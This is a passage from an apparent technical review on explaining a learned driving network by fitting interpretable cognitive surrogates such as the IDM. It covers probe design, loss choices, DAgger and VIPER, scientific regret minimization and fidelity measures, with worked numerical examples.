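At 20 m/s, the two drivers behave identically. Changing the actual gap doesn't distinguish them, because both compare it with the same 32 m. Slowing the car ahead doesn't either, because the closing-speed term adds the same amount to both desired gaps. (If the car ahead pulls away at more than about 3 m/s, the headway term begins to drop out of the formula and the drivers do differ, but at a gap of 40 m their accelerations differ by less than 0.04 m/s².) If the engineer ran all her probes at this speed, every combination for which the minimum gap plus 20 times the headway equals 32 m would fit equally well. An optimiser would still return one of them, and she couldn't tell from the quality of the fit that the choice was arbitrary.

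One probe at 5 m/s is enough to tell drivers A and B apart. When each is 14 m behind a car travelling at the same speed, driver A accelerates at about 0.5 m/s² and driver B keeps a constant speed.

The probe speeds should also be far apart. The headway is the difference between the two desired gaps divided by the difference in speed, which for driver A is (32 − 9.5) / 15 = 1.5 s. If the engineer can determine each desired gap only to within half a metre, her headway estimate could be off by up to 0.07 s with probes at 20 and 5 m/s. With probes at 20 and 18 m/s, the error could reach 0.5 s, which is more than the difference between the two drivers' headways.

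Motorway recordings have the same weakness, since most of the driving in them is within a narrow range of speeds. To study slow driving, an analyst using recordings of people needs one that includes a traffic jam, whereas the engineer can set the speed to 5 m/s when querying the learned model.

### Recording the response

The engineer should record the network's whole distribution over actions in each probe, not just the most likely action. If the probability of braking rises from 10% to 45% as the gap shrinks, the most likely action stays the same, and she would miss the change. If she can only sample the network's actions, a thousand runs will estimate each probability to within about three percentage points.

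She then has to express the outputs of the network and the surrogate in the same terms. SMART-R1 assigns probabilities to short template motions, while the IDM gives a single acceleration. She can calculate the acceleration each template implies and sort the templates into bins, such as "brakes harder than 2 m/s²". To turn the IDM's single value into a distribution, she can treat it as the centre of a bell curve and fit the curve's width along with the other parameters.

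Psychologists add a similar layer of noise when they fit models to people. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, distinguish an agent's internal decision from its observable action, which can deviate from the decision at random. With people, this noise accounts for every influence on the action that the experimenter can't observe. The engineer, however, can measure how much the network's actions vary in a fixed situation. If the fitted curve is much wider than that variation, the extra width comes from the surrogate's error.

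### Choosing a loss

A loss is a number that measures how badly the surrogate matches the network, and fitting means finding the surrogate parameters that make the loss small. We write f(a | s) for the probability that the network takes action a in situation s, and g(a | s) for the surrogate's probability of the same action.

If the engineer has sampled actions aᵢ in situations sᵢ, she can use the negative log-likelihood:

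loss = −Σ log g(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The fitting loss is small when the surrogate assigns high probability to the actions the network took. Ostwald and colleagues use the corresponding sum of log probabilities to fit people's choices, one decision at a time.

If she has the network's full distribution, she can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence and average it over the probes:

KL(f ‖ g) = Σ f(a | s) · log [f(a | s) / g(a | s)]

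Suppose the network has a 60% probability of braking in some merge. A surrogate with a 50% probability of braking has a divergence of 0.02, and one with a 90% probability has a divergence of 0.31. Using the divergence avoids sampling error, but with enough samples the likelihood favours the same parameters, because the two differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the surrogate.

Both losses heavily penalise a surrogate that assigns very low probability to something the network does, which can produce misleading averages. Suppose the network brakes at 4 m/s² in half of the runs and does not brake in the other half, because it sometimes treats the merging car as yielding. The best-fitting single bell curve is centred on braking at 2 m/s², which the network never does. The engineer would see a moderately cautious driver instead of two kinds of response, so she should look at the network's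 distributions before choosing the form of the surrogate's distribution.

The third option is to let the network and the surrogate each drive from the same starting point and measure how far apart they end up. With x_f(t) and x_g(t) for their positions at each of N time steps, the trajectory distance is:

distance = √[(1/N) Σ ‖x_f(t) − x_g(t)‖²]

This loss includes the effects of earlier errors, which the other two losses ignore. But it can be large even when the surrogate is right, because two runs of the same stochastic network will differ. The engineer should first measure the distance between pairs of network runs, since a surrogate can't be expected to match an individual run more closely than another network run does.

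### Estimating the parameters

With a model like the IDM, a standard optimiser can adjust the parameters until the loss stops falling. The engineer should run it from several starting values, since a single run can stop at a local minimum.

The engineer should also check whether her procedure can find a known answer. In a parameter-recovery test, she picks parameter values, simulates the surrogate in her probes, and fits a fresh copy to the simulated output. If the fit doesn't recover the original values, the probes cannot determine them. In the constructed example, this test would have exposed the problem at 20 m/s before she queried the network. Ostwald and colleagues also run model-recovery tests, which check whether the procedure picks the right model from several candidates. The engineer could simulate one driver who detects merging cars late and another who accepts small gaps, and see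 whether her procedure can distinguish them.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, apply the same principle to explanations. They wrote simple agents by hand for rescue missions in a grid world, so they knew each agent's goals and could check the explanations against them. In one case, a rubble-clearing robot moves east, as it would whether it was exploring or going to clear rubble. For that move, a decision tree fitted to the exploring robot tests mainly for unexplored rooms, while one fitted to the robot going to clear rubble tests for rubble. Zhang and colleagues caution that a decision tree doesn't explicitly model causes, but the example shows how a surrogate fitted to many situations can help interpret an action that is ambiguous in a single situation.

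### When the likelihood has no formula

Computing the likelihood requires the probability of each action under the surrogate, which many cognitive models don't provide directly. An accumulator that receives constant evidence has a known formula for its response times, but there is usually no such formula when the evidence changes from moment to moment, as looming does. The collision-avoidance model of Schumann and colleagues also samples possible paths and plans at random, so it is easy to run but hard to reduce to an equation for action probabilities.

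Simulation-based inference gets around this by running the model many times. To estimate the probability that an accumulator responds between 1.4 and 1.5 s after the start of a merge, the engineer can simulate it 10,000 times. If 430 of the responses fall in that interval, the probability is about 4.3%.

This works for a single response time but not for a whole drive, because no simulated drive will match 80 time steps of the network's driving exactly. The engineer therefore reduces each drive to a few summaries, such as when braking begins, how hard the car brakes and how small the gap becomes. She then draws thousands of parameter sets from a plausible range and runs the surrogate with each. The simplest method keeps only the sets whose summaries come close to the network's. A newer method trains a second neural network on the simulated drives to estimate which parameters could have produced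 a set of summaries, then applies it to the driver network's summaries. This second network only helps with the fitting, so the explanation still consists of the cognitive model and its parameters.

Either method shows ambiguity by giving a range of plausible values instead of a single best one. In the constructed example, probes at 20 m/s would have produced a long ridge of equally plausible combinations of minimum gap and headway.

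The choice of summaries matters as much as the choice of probes. If the engineer records only the time at which braking begins, and at only one closing speed, she can't distinguish a high looming threshold from a high accumulation threshold, because either can produce the same delay. The methods also assume that some parameter setting of the cognitive model could have produced the data. This is false to some degree, because a driver network is not an accumulator, and the estimated range can be narrow but wrong. She should therefore simulate the surrogate with the estimated parameters and check that it drives like the network.

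### Why recorded states are not enough

A surrogate that closely matches the network in every recorded situation can still fail when it drives. If it brakes 0.1 m/s² less than the network at every moment, then after eight seconds it is travelling 0.8 m/s faster and is 3.2 m further forward. It may now be closer to the merging car than the network ever gets, so the engineer has no recorded network response for comparison.

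DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, collects the missing responses. The engineer fits a first surrogate to situations that the network encounters and lets this surrogate drive in simulation. She then runs the network on each situation the surrogate gets into, adds the network's responses to her data and fits the surrogate again. After several rounds, the data cover the situations that the surrogate's mistakes lead to. Zhang and colleagues use this method to fit their decision trees.

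Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) point out in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* that DAgger's drawback in most uses is that it needs an expert who is always available to answer questions. A human driver would struggle to say how hard she would have braked in thousands of situations she didn't get herself into, but a network can output its braking for each one immediately.

How the extra data help depends on the surrogate. A decision tree can gain new rules for new situations, so DAgger can repair it. The IDM has only five parameters and applies the same formula everywhere. If its output still differs from the network's in the new situations after refitting, the formula itself may be wrong, and the engineer may need to change it.

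VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, builds on DAgger by giving more weight to situations in which a wrong action is costly. It measures the cost with the network's own estimates of future reward:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the network's expected reward from situation s onward, and Q(s, a) is its expected reward if it takes action a first. The minimum picks out the worst available action. Suppose the expected reward is 100 both on an open road and in a tight merge, but the worst action lowers it to 98 on the open road and to 0 in the merge. The merge then counts fifty times as much.

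This suits the engineer's interest in late braking, but a network trained by behaviour cloning has no estimates of future reward. She would have to define how bad a wrong action is herself, perhaps by how much closer to a collision it would bring the car. A surrogate weighted this way may also describe ordinary driving badly.

Dispoto and colleagues' method, EXPLAIN, fits a simple linear policy to a fixed set of recorded runs, without repeated queries. It adds a term based on the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better an action is than the network's usual choice. In a pole-balancing task with 100 possible actions, many of which had the same effect, the advantage term gave a higher average score than imitation alone, with less variation between runs. In a second task, driving a car out of a valley, imitation alone was enough. In a trading task, the fitted coefficients showed that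 the original policy had learned to buy when the volume of the best bids exceeded that of the best offers, and to sell when it didn't.

However, the advantage term is a poor choice for explaining a fault, because it rewards the surrogate for good actions whether or not the network takes them. If the network's value estimates correctly show that braking a second earlier would have been better, the term pulls the surrogate toward braking earlier. The surrogate would then drive better than the network but no longer show the behaviour the engineer wanted to explain.

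### How well distillation works

The most detailed recent results come from games, not driving. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) fitted simple models to networks that play the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. It used only situations in which the choice between two actions was close, 36 for the nine actions in Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for the 18 actions in Road Runner. A later study, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), used every situation that the networks encountered over many games, and added LunarLander, a simulated moon landing. Both studies measure agreement as the share of situations in which the surrogate and the network choose the same action. In the table, DQN and PPO are two methods of training a network by reward.

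| Study | Game and network | Surrogate | Agreement | Score compared with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and Zhao | Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | Logistic regression | 82.9% | Noticeably worse |
| Qian and Zhao | Road Runner, DQN | Decision tree | 54.7% | Slightly better |
| Qian and colleagues | LunarLander, DQN | Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% of the network's score |
| Qian and colleagues | LunarLander, DQN | Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% of the network's score |

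In LunarLander, the decision tree agreed with the network more often than the logistic regression did but scored less than a quarter as high. Qian and colleagues conclude that the score should be the primary measure and agreement a secondary one. That makes sense if the surrogate is meant to replace the network with something simpler, but a surrogate meant to explain the network also fails if it scores twice as high as the network, because it doesn't reproduce the network's mistakes.

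High agreement can also be trivial. In both Atari games, one of the networks in the later study took the same action in every situation, so every surrogate matched it. Motorway driving is close to this case because a network rarely changes what it is doing. If the network brakes in 2% of time steps, a surrogate that never brakes agrees with it 98% of the time but doesn't explain why it brakes late.

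Qian and colleagues print only the first three levels of each tree to keep it legible, but the agreement and scores they report come from the full tree. The printed tree is therefore a different model from the one they tested. An engineer who plans to show colleagues a simplified surrogate should measure how well the simplified version fits.

### Testing on unseen scenarios and reporting failures

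The engineer needs to set aside some probes to test whether the surrogate works beyond those she used to fit it. She should hold back whole scenarios rather than individual time steps, because steps a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and fitting the surrogate to one in effect fits it to the next. Some of the test scenarios should also cover conditions she didn't use for fitting. If she fitted the surrogate to merges at 15 to 25 m/s with one car on the ramp, she could test it at 30 m/s or with two cars. She should run both open-loop and closed-loop tests, with fidelity measures suited to each.

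She should then report where the surrogate fails as well as how often. An average error of 0.3 m/s² could mean a small error everywhere or a large one in every late merge, and only the second would undermine her explanation. Listing the residuals by speed, gap and scenario type would show which it is.

*A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, by Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, describes a decision tree fitted to the software that controls two unmanned boats. This is not a driving case, and the software is deterministic rather than a learned network. The tree used five facts about the state of the mission to predict which of six behaviours a boat was carrying out, such as travelling to a site, surveying it or holding position. It was right about 90% of the time in simulation and 99% in a trial on the Charles River in Boston.

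In the trial, the tree confused only two behaviours, surveying and travelling. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that this happened because the software uses an internal variable that the tree did not receive. An engineer who saw only the 99% figure would not know to look for that variable. The figure also overstates the tree's performance, because the trial left out holding position, one of the behaviours that the tree had confused with others in simulation.

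### The closest cases in driving

Decision trees are the most direct examples of surrogates in driving, and Kuznietsov and colleagues describe several in their review. Mishra and colleagues trained a tree on the situations and actions of a route-planning agent and displayed it in a visual interface, which students and experts understood better than written explanations. Omeiza and colleagues derived trees from descriptions of traffic scenes and turned them into sentences, but Kuznietsov and colleagues say the method is described in too little detail to judge how well it would work in new scenes. Schmidt and colleagues trained a tree to imitate a network that had learned to drive safely and used the tree to monitor motion planning, but evaluated it only on lane changes.

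These trees, like the 12-metre braking rule discussed earlier, give the conditions under which a vehicle acts but can't distinguish late detection from a preference for short gaps.

The cognitive model in CEMA describes how people select causes, not how they drive. Kuznietsov and colleagues report that CEMA's explanations were evaluated online with more than 200 people, against a baseline of human-written explanations. For the late-braking network, CEMA's explanation might be that the car braked because another car entered its lane. That would be a natural answer to a passenger's question, but it would not tell the engineer why the car braked a second late.

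The closest match to a cognitive surrogate comes from Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. They model a driver who attends to only some of the objects in a scene and plans as if the others weren't there. Attending to more objects leads to better plans but costs effort. The driver also has biases toward or away from certain kinds of object, such as a habit of ignoring ice. If C is a set of objects, the probability that the driver attends to it is:

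P(C | s) ∝ exp[value of the resulting plan − number of objects in C + bias(s, C)]

The aim is to estimate the biases from the driver's actions. Since nobody can observe what the driver attended to, the likelihood has to cover every possibility:

P(actions | biases) = Σ P(C | s₁) · Π π(aₜ | sₜ, C)

For each set of objects, the product gives the probability that a driver attending only to those objects would have taken all of the recorded actions. The sum weights each probability by how likely the driver was to attend to that set at the start. This works only if there are few possible sets, so in the realistic driving scenes the driver is allowed to attend to just one other vehicle at a time.

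They began with a small grid world containing parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different known biases and tried to recover each driver's biases from 125 drives. They recovered the biases about ice and cones accurately, but the bias about parked cars was harder to recover. Hitting a parked car cost 100 points and ended the drive, while the biases ranged from −50 to 50, so drivers often had good reason to attend to parked cars whatever their bias. A parameter can thus be part of the model that generated the behaviour and still barely affect it.

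The researchers also tested whether a model with the wrong psychological assumptions could imitate an inattentive driver. They took a driver who tended to ignore ice and fitted a model that assumes the driver notices everything but may have unusual preferences, including a liking for ice. The fitted model drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach its goal. It crossed the first of two patches of ice but largely avoided the second, while the original driver crossed both about equally often. This is encouraging for the engineer, who also wants to tell whether a behavior comes from perception or preference. But the researchers picked the scenario to show that the two explanations can lead to different behavior, so the result doesn't show how often they do.

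For the realistic test, the researchers chose ten scenes from Waymo's recordings, including merges, lane changes and yielding. The driver was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. The researchers made the network inattentive by removing vehicles from its input, according to biases they had set about how the other vehicles were moving relative to the driver's. They report that they could reliably recover these biases from 80 drives for each of 215 simulated drivers, or about 12 minutes of driving per driver. They needed at least that much driving for the estimates to settle.

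The drivers in this study are therefore learned agents, not people, and their biases are artificial. The fitted model also contains the same network that produced the driving and hides vehicles from it in the same way, so the study is a large parameter-recovery test. It shows that the procedure can find attentional biases when the cognitive model is exactly right, but it does not explain the network's own planning. Banerjee and colleagues name tests on human behaviour as an important next step. To use the method as a surrogate, the engineer would instead have to fit the attention model to the unaltered outputs of her own network, where nobody knows the true biases or whether the network has any.

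## Revising the cognitive model where the network predicts better

Sometimes no parameter values make the surrogate drive like the network. Suppose half of the engineer's probe merges have a car in the lane to the left. When a car is there, the network brakes 0.4 m/s² harder than her fitted surrogate, and when the lane is empty, it brakes 0.4 m/s² more gently. The surrogate receives no information about that lane, so the best fit is a compromise between the two cases and more fitting won't help.

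The modeler has to change the cognitive model itself, and can use the residuals, the differences between the two models' predictions, to work out how. The network may be braking late because it behaves like a driver who could still change lanes. The modeler could add a term that reduces braking when the left lane is free, refit the surrogate, and check on new probes whether the pattern in the residuals has gone.

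Psychologists use a similar procedure to improve theories of people. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) train a network on human choices and fit a cognitive model to the same data. They find the cases where the two disagree most, work out what those cases have in common, add a term for it to the cognitive model, and fit that model to the human choices again. They repeat this until the cognitive model predicts people about as well as the network does. "Regret" means avoidable error, so the cognitive model should be judged only on its mistakes in cases that the network shows to be predictable.

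This approach fits the cognitive model to data from people in every round, so it produces a theory of people rather than a surrogate of the network.

### Why the network is a better guide than the data

It may seem odd to look for flaws in a theory of people by comparing it with a network. The reason is noise. With h, f and g for people, the network and the cognitive model as before, write y for one recorded human response, which is the average response h(s) plus noise. There are then two residuals to choose from:

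raw residual = y − g(s)

smoothed residual = f(s) − g(s)

Agrawal and colleagues work out the average square of each, with σ² for the variance of the noise:

E[(y − g)²] = E[(h − g)²] + σ²

E[(f − g)²] = E[(h − g)²] + 2·E[(h − g)(f − h)] + E[(f − h)²]

The first term in both lines is the cognitive model's true error, E[(h − g)²]. The raw residual adds the noise to it. The smoothed residual adds the network's error and a middle term that depends on whether the two models tend to err together.

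Suppose the cognitive model is off by 0.5 m/s² and individual drivers typically differ from the average by 1 m/s². The mean squared raw residual is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and only a fifth of that comes from the cognitive model's error. If the network is off by 0.3 m/s² and its errors are uncorrelated with the cognitive model's, the mean squared smoothed residual is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, and about three quarters of that comes from the cognitive model's error. Sorting the residuals by size increases this difference, because the largest raw residuals in a very large dataset mostly reflect the most extreme noise.

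Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the smoothed residuals are the better guide when the last two terms of the second line sum to less than σ². Nobody can observe h, so in practice they wait until the network predicts human choices better than the cognitive model does. The mathematical condition is not quite enough by itself, because if the network made exactly the same mistakes as the cognitive model, the smoothed residuals would be zero everywhere. That would satisfy the condition, but the researchers would find nothing to fix. The practical rule excludes that extreme case, but the two models can still share some mistakes.

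### Fifteen million moral decisions

Agrawal and colleagues tested their approach on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a driverless car should kill when it cannot avoid everyone. The data concern moral judgement and don't show how people drive. From roughly forty million decisions, they used the 15,226,477 in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

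The starting model calculates a value for each group by adding up the values of its characters (a girl, a doctor, a dog), then subtracting one penalty if saving the group requires swerving and another if the group is crossing illegally. The probability of saving the group on the left is then e^(left value) / (e^(left value) + e^(right value)). This model has 22 parameters, compared with more than 3,000 in the network.

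The largest raw residual came from a dilemma in which the car is heading for four people and could swerve into a dog and three cats. In the data, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill the people. The cognitive model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues looked at 44 similar dilemmas, in which between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants made that choice, and concluded that the data for the first dilemma were noisy. Chance would almost never produce 99.4% from 649 independent answers, so a fault in the data seems likelier than ordinary noise. A researcher who relied on the raw residuals would have started by trying to explain a preference for saving the animals that people probably don't have.

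The largest smoothed residuals were more useful. They came from dilemmas in which the car must either stay in its lane and kill a person crossing illegally, or swerve and hit an animal crossing legally. In one of them, 30% of 2,541 participants chose to kill the person. The network predicted 27% and the cognitive model 70%, because the cognitive model's two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. The researchers therefore added a principle that people come before animals whatever the circumstances. Other residuals pointed to a preference for the young. Both preferences matched dimensions that the experiment's designers had deliberately varied, so the first revision added all six such dimensions. Later revisions added finer distinctions and then combinations of two and three features.

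| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting cognitive model | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| After the first revision | 0.760 | 0.823 |
| After the fourth revision | 0.768 | 0.830 |
| Network | 0.768 | 0.833 |

Accuracy here is the share of choices the model predicts correctly in dilemmas held back from fitting. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen case of one outcome above a randomly chosen case of the other.

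Four rounds of revision raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, a small gain but enough to close the gap with the network. The final model is also harder to understand than the first. Agrawal and colleagues call it entirely interpretable because every feature has a name and a weight, but Cornelisse's doubt about models with 20 interacting parameters also applies to three-way combinations.

The better argument for the method is the effects it found. After the researchers added the principle about people and animals, the model began to mispredict choices between criminals and animals, and they had to give criminals a separate term. They then ran a preregistered experiment with new participants, who saved criminals from the car at rates 11% to 28% lower than they saved other people when the alternative was a dog. Two more preregistered experiments tested other effects found in the residuals,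 and 18 of the researchers' 20 predictions were correct.

### When the residual is the network's mistake

The same residuals can also show what the cognitive model is missing. If an engineer fits the model to human drivers and subtracts its predictions from a network's, the differences show what the network does that the model doesn't predict. These will include both human habits that the model leaves out and behaviors found only in the network.

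The second kind is a hazard for a psychologist because it would put a false principle into a theory of people, but it may be exactly what the engineer is looking for. To tell which kind she has found, she has to check whether people also brake later when the left lane is free. If they do, the network has learned something true about them and she should leave it alone. If they don't, she should retrain it.

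One check is to go back to the recordings and pool similar situations, as Agrawal and colleagues did with their 44 dilemmas. A single merge is weak evidence of what people do when the left lane is free, but the average over several hundred might be enough. She should also compare the network with held-out human data from that kind of merge, because a network that predicts people better overall can still predict them worse in particular situations. Training a few more networks with different starting weights takes less work, and a residual that appears in only one of them is probably an accident of training.

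Of these checks, only a new experiment, for instance in a driving simulator, doesn't depend on the original recordings. The others don't help if those recordings are misleading. If the logs omit the obstacles that made drivers stop, as Wang and colleagues warn, every network trained on them may learn the same unexplained stops, and held-out logs from the same sensors will appear to confirm the pattern.

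Agrawal and colleagues give a further reason to keep a person involved. They cite medical-imaging networks that had learned to identify which hospital an image came from instead of learning to recognise disease from the image alone. A researcher who has to name each new term and explain why it makes psychological sense would probably reject "hospital". Rejecting such a term helps when the goal is a theory of people. In a surrogate, the engineer would want to keep the term and label it as psychologically meaningless, since it is part of how the network behaves.

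### Structure in what had counted as noise

Cognitive models usually have a noise parameter, which captures whatever the rest of the model can't explain. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, asked how much of that noise is real. They pooled data from 1,392 people who had played a game with two slot machines. After four instructed plays, a player makes either one free choice or six. With six, it helps to try the less familiar machine early, and people's first free choice is more erratic than when they have only one. The standard model explains choices by the average reward seen so far, a bonus for information and a preference for one side, and treats the rest as noise.

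The researchers trained seven networks on the same choices. On a measure of fit where 0 means always predicting the same probability and 1 means perfect prediction, the standard model scored 0.217 and the networks scored between 0.312 and 0.385. Some of what had been treated as noise was therefore structure that the standard model could not express.

The study's main finding, however, is that the networks hardly closed the gap in accuracy between long and short games, which they should have done if the extra variability in the longer games were hidden structure. When given the player's identity, the networks predicted 81.9% of first choices correctly in short games and 75.9% in long ones, compared with 79.9% and 73.7% for the standard model fitted to each player separately. Luo and colleagues take this as consistent with real randomness, but point out that a network can only find measured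 causes, and nobody measured where the players were looking or whether they were bored. They also did not examine what the networks had learned, so the study does not reach the step of adding a term to the standard model.

Traffic recordings have the same limitation, as the unrecorded wave from a merging driver showed. They also contain residuals that have a pattern but don't clearly point to a missing term. *When Context Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that much of the variation in how people follow other cars remains after its model accounts for the usual context, and that this remaining variation is correlated over time, in a way that can change between free-flowing traffic and close following. A driver who brakes a little harder than predicted now will probably still be doing so a moment later. An analyst who treats those moments as independent can mistake one long deviation for dozens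 of pieces of evidence for a new term.

### Automating the revisions

Scientific regret minimization is hard to apply in practice because it needs a dataset large enough to train a good network and a person to spot the pattern in the residuals, which Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) call the "method of staring". In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, they replace both the trained network and the person with language models.

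The network in their version is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) made it by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 70B on 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, all described in words. It predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than specialised cognitive models did in all but one of the experiments compared. Centaur models people in laboratory tasks and has no particular connection with driving.

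In the 2025 study, participants chose the better of two fictitious products over 96 trials. Four experts, whose judgements were 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% reliable, approved or rejected each product. The researchers started from three simple models. The first counts approvals, the second weights each approval by the expert's reliability, and the third, take-the-best, follows the most reliable expert who distinguishes between the products. If the most reliable expert approves only product A, the next two approve only product B, and the last treats both alike, take-the-best chooses A, while the weighted model chooses B by 1.5 to 0.9.

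In each round, a program fits the current cognitive model to each participant and picks out the trials where Centaur predicted the person's choice clearly better than the cognitive model did. It sends those trials and the cognitive model's code to a second language model, Qwen3-32B, which rewrites the code. Binz and colleagues repeated this five-round process ten times from each starting model. A typical revision gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, which produces behaviour between take-the-best and the weighted sum.

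They measured fit with the Akaike information criterion, which is twice the number of free parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, so a lower score is better. A model that guessed at random on all 96 trials would score about 133. They show the starting scores only in a graph, but report that the revisions improved the score for every participant. The final models averaged 80.72, the best of them scored 71.73, and Centaur scored 72.5.

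The best model's narrow win over Centaur is weak evidence. The model was the best of 30 attempts, and the criterion penalizes only free parameters, not the constants and rules that Qwen3 wrote into the code after seeing the trials where the model had failed. Scoring the revised models on people whose choices were not used to revise them would be a fairer test.

There is also some doubt about Centaur as a standard, because other researchers have reported that it keeps most of its accuracy when they delete the instructions or leave only the person's earlier choices. This suggests that it may rely on patterns in the sequence of choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. Their result was more reassuring, because the models lost 75.7% of what they had gained from training when Oh and Gobet masked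 the content of the stimuli and the feedback. On experiments outside the training data, though, the models predicted much less accurately and differed far more from one another. Oh and Gobet conclude that such a model reliably estimates how predictable people are only in the kinds of experiment it was trained on. Similarly, if a driving network was trained only on ordinary motorway traffic and its prediction for a near-crash differs from a cognitive model's, the difference is poor evidence of what people do.

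The engineer already has her network, so the first obstacle doesn't affect her, but the second does. A language model could look through thousands of residuals and propose terms. She would still need to test each term on new probes and check that it does what its name suggests. In the work of Punzo and colleagues, the anticipation term improved the fit but also raised the collision rate.

### Searching for a whole formula

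Adding one term at a time assumes the basic form of the model is right. Symbolic regression instead searches for the formula itself. The analyst supplies variables, such as speed and gap, and operations, such as addition and division. A program combines these into thousands of candidate formulas, scores each by how well it fits, usually with a penalty for length, and builds new candidates from parts of the best ones.

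Angah, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Car-Following Dynamics from Trajectory Data Through Deep Learning*, use one neural network to propose car-following formulas piece by piece and a second, trained on vehicle trajectories, to suggest which variables act together. They fitted the formulas directly to the trajectories, not to a network's outputs. They generated the trajectories in the simulator SUMO from known car-following formulas, rather than recording human drivers, to test whether the search could recover those formulas.

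The search did well on the Krauss model, in which a driver picks the highest speed that still allows a safe stop. All ten runs found the exact formula with up to 3% noise in the data, and at least one run found it even with 10% noise. The researchers made the search easier by supplying the two constants from which the numbers in the formula derive.

It failed on an older model in which the follower's change of speed is 1.2 × speed × speed difference / gap^1.1. Even without noise, the best result was 1.01 × speed × speed difference / (gap − 0.16). The two formulas differ by about 2% at a gap of 5 m, but at 50 m the wrong one gives a response 25% too strong. An analyst could easily mistake the 0.16 m for a minimum distance the driver keeps, but the formula that produced the data has no such term.

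In *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following laws from multi-source trajectory data*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) also fitted their formulas directly to trajectories, this time recorded from real traffic on American and German motorways. Their procedure resembles scientific regret minimization, but with classical car-following models in place of the network. After each round, a small decision tree identifies the driving conditions in which the best formula so far does worse than a classical model, and an AI agent proposes changes to address them. An evolutionary search runs alongside this process. The researchers reject candidate formulas that break physical rules. Without those rules, the resulting formula had a gap error of 8.8 m on a separate motorway dataset, compared with 1.3 m for the full method.

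With d for the gap and Δv for the closing speed, as in the IDM, the formula they arrived at is:

acceleration = λ·[V(d) − v] − k·(v/d)·(1 + d₀/d)·Δv

V(d) = v₀·(d − d₀) / (d − d₀ + v₀·T)

The first part moves the driver's speed toward V(d), a speed that suits the gap, at a rate λ. The second makes her brake when she is closing on the car ahead. She brakes harder at high speed and short range, and k sets the strength of the braking.

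Three of the five parameters, the desired speed v₀, the standstill gap d₀ and the headway T, also appear in the IDM, but not all of them mean the same thing here. With a desired speed of 30 m/s, a standstill gap of 2 m and a headway of 1.5 s, the IDM driver settles at a gap of about 36 m behind a car travelling at a steady 20 m/s, while the driver in the new formula settles at 92 m. Headways from the two formulas are therefore not comparable. Xu and colleagues give a similar warning about their reaction delay of 0.1 s, which fitted best among the values they tried but does not establish how fast people react.

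They compared the formula with seven classical models on three other datasets. When they fitted every model separately to each trajectory, the new formula had the smallest errors throughout. On the Waymo recordings, its average gap error was 0.52 m, against 0.67 m for the Gipps model, an older formula based on safe speeds, and 0.69 m for the IDM. When they used a single set of parameters for all the Waymo drivers, the errors of these three models were roughly eight to ten times as large. The Gipps model was then slightly better than the new formula, at 5.17 m against 5.37 m. In both tests, the researchers scored the models on the same trajectories they had fitted them to, and they left prediction of unseen trajectories to future work.

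If the engineer ran either search on her network's accelerations in probe scenarios, she could settle a case like the 0.16 m by testing new situations, which a fixed set of recordings doesn't allow. When two candidate formulas agree at 5 m and disagree at 50 m, she can put the network 50 m behind another car and see which formula its accelerations match.

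## Measuring how well the surrogate matches the network and the human driver

The engineer has to measure her surrogate's fidelity however she obtained it, and no single number measures it well. Common measures can rank the same two surrogates differently, and some are barely affected by the one-second delay she wants to explain.

### What each measure misses

Action agreement can be high for a surrogate that never brakes, and it may not distinguish that surrogate from one that brakes late. In a hypothetical example, a network drives for 100 seconds, or 1,000 time steps, and brakes once, for two seconds. A surrogate that never brakes agrees with it 98% of the time. A surrogate that brakes for two seconds but starts one second late also agrees 98% of the time, because it is wrong for ten steps at the start and ten at the end. The engineer can distinguish them by counting only the steps in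 which the network brakes, since the late surrogate matches half of those steps and the one that never brakes matches none.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the two models' whole action distributions, but it doesn't measure how far apart the actions are. If the network always brakes at 2 m/s² and the surrogate gives that action a 10% probability, the divergence is 2.3 whether the other 90% goes to braking at 3 m/s² or to accelerating at 1 m/s². The earth mover's distance accounts for this by multiplying the misplaced probability by its distance from the network's action, which gives 0.9 for the harder braking and 2.7 for the acceleration.

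The divergence used for fitting also gives little penalty to actions that only the surrogate takes. Suppose the network always holds its speed on an open road, while the surrogate has a 1% chance of braking hard at each time step. The divergence is only 0.01, but a surrogate that draws a new action ten times a second would brake hard about once every ten seconds.

Open-loop acceleration error is the average difference between the two models' accelerations when both respond to the same history. In another constructed example, a surrogate is off by 0.1 m/s² in 99% of time steps and by 4 m/s² in the remaining 1%. Its mean absolute error is:

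0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 4 = 0.139 m/s²

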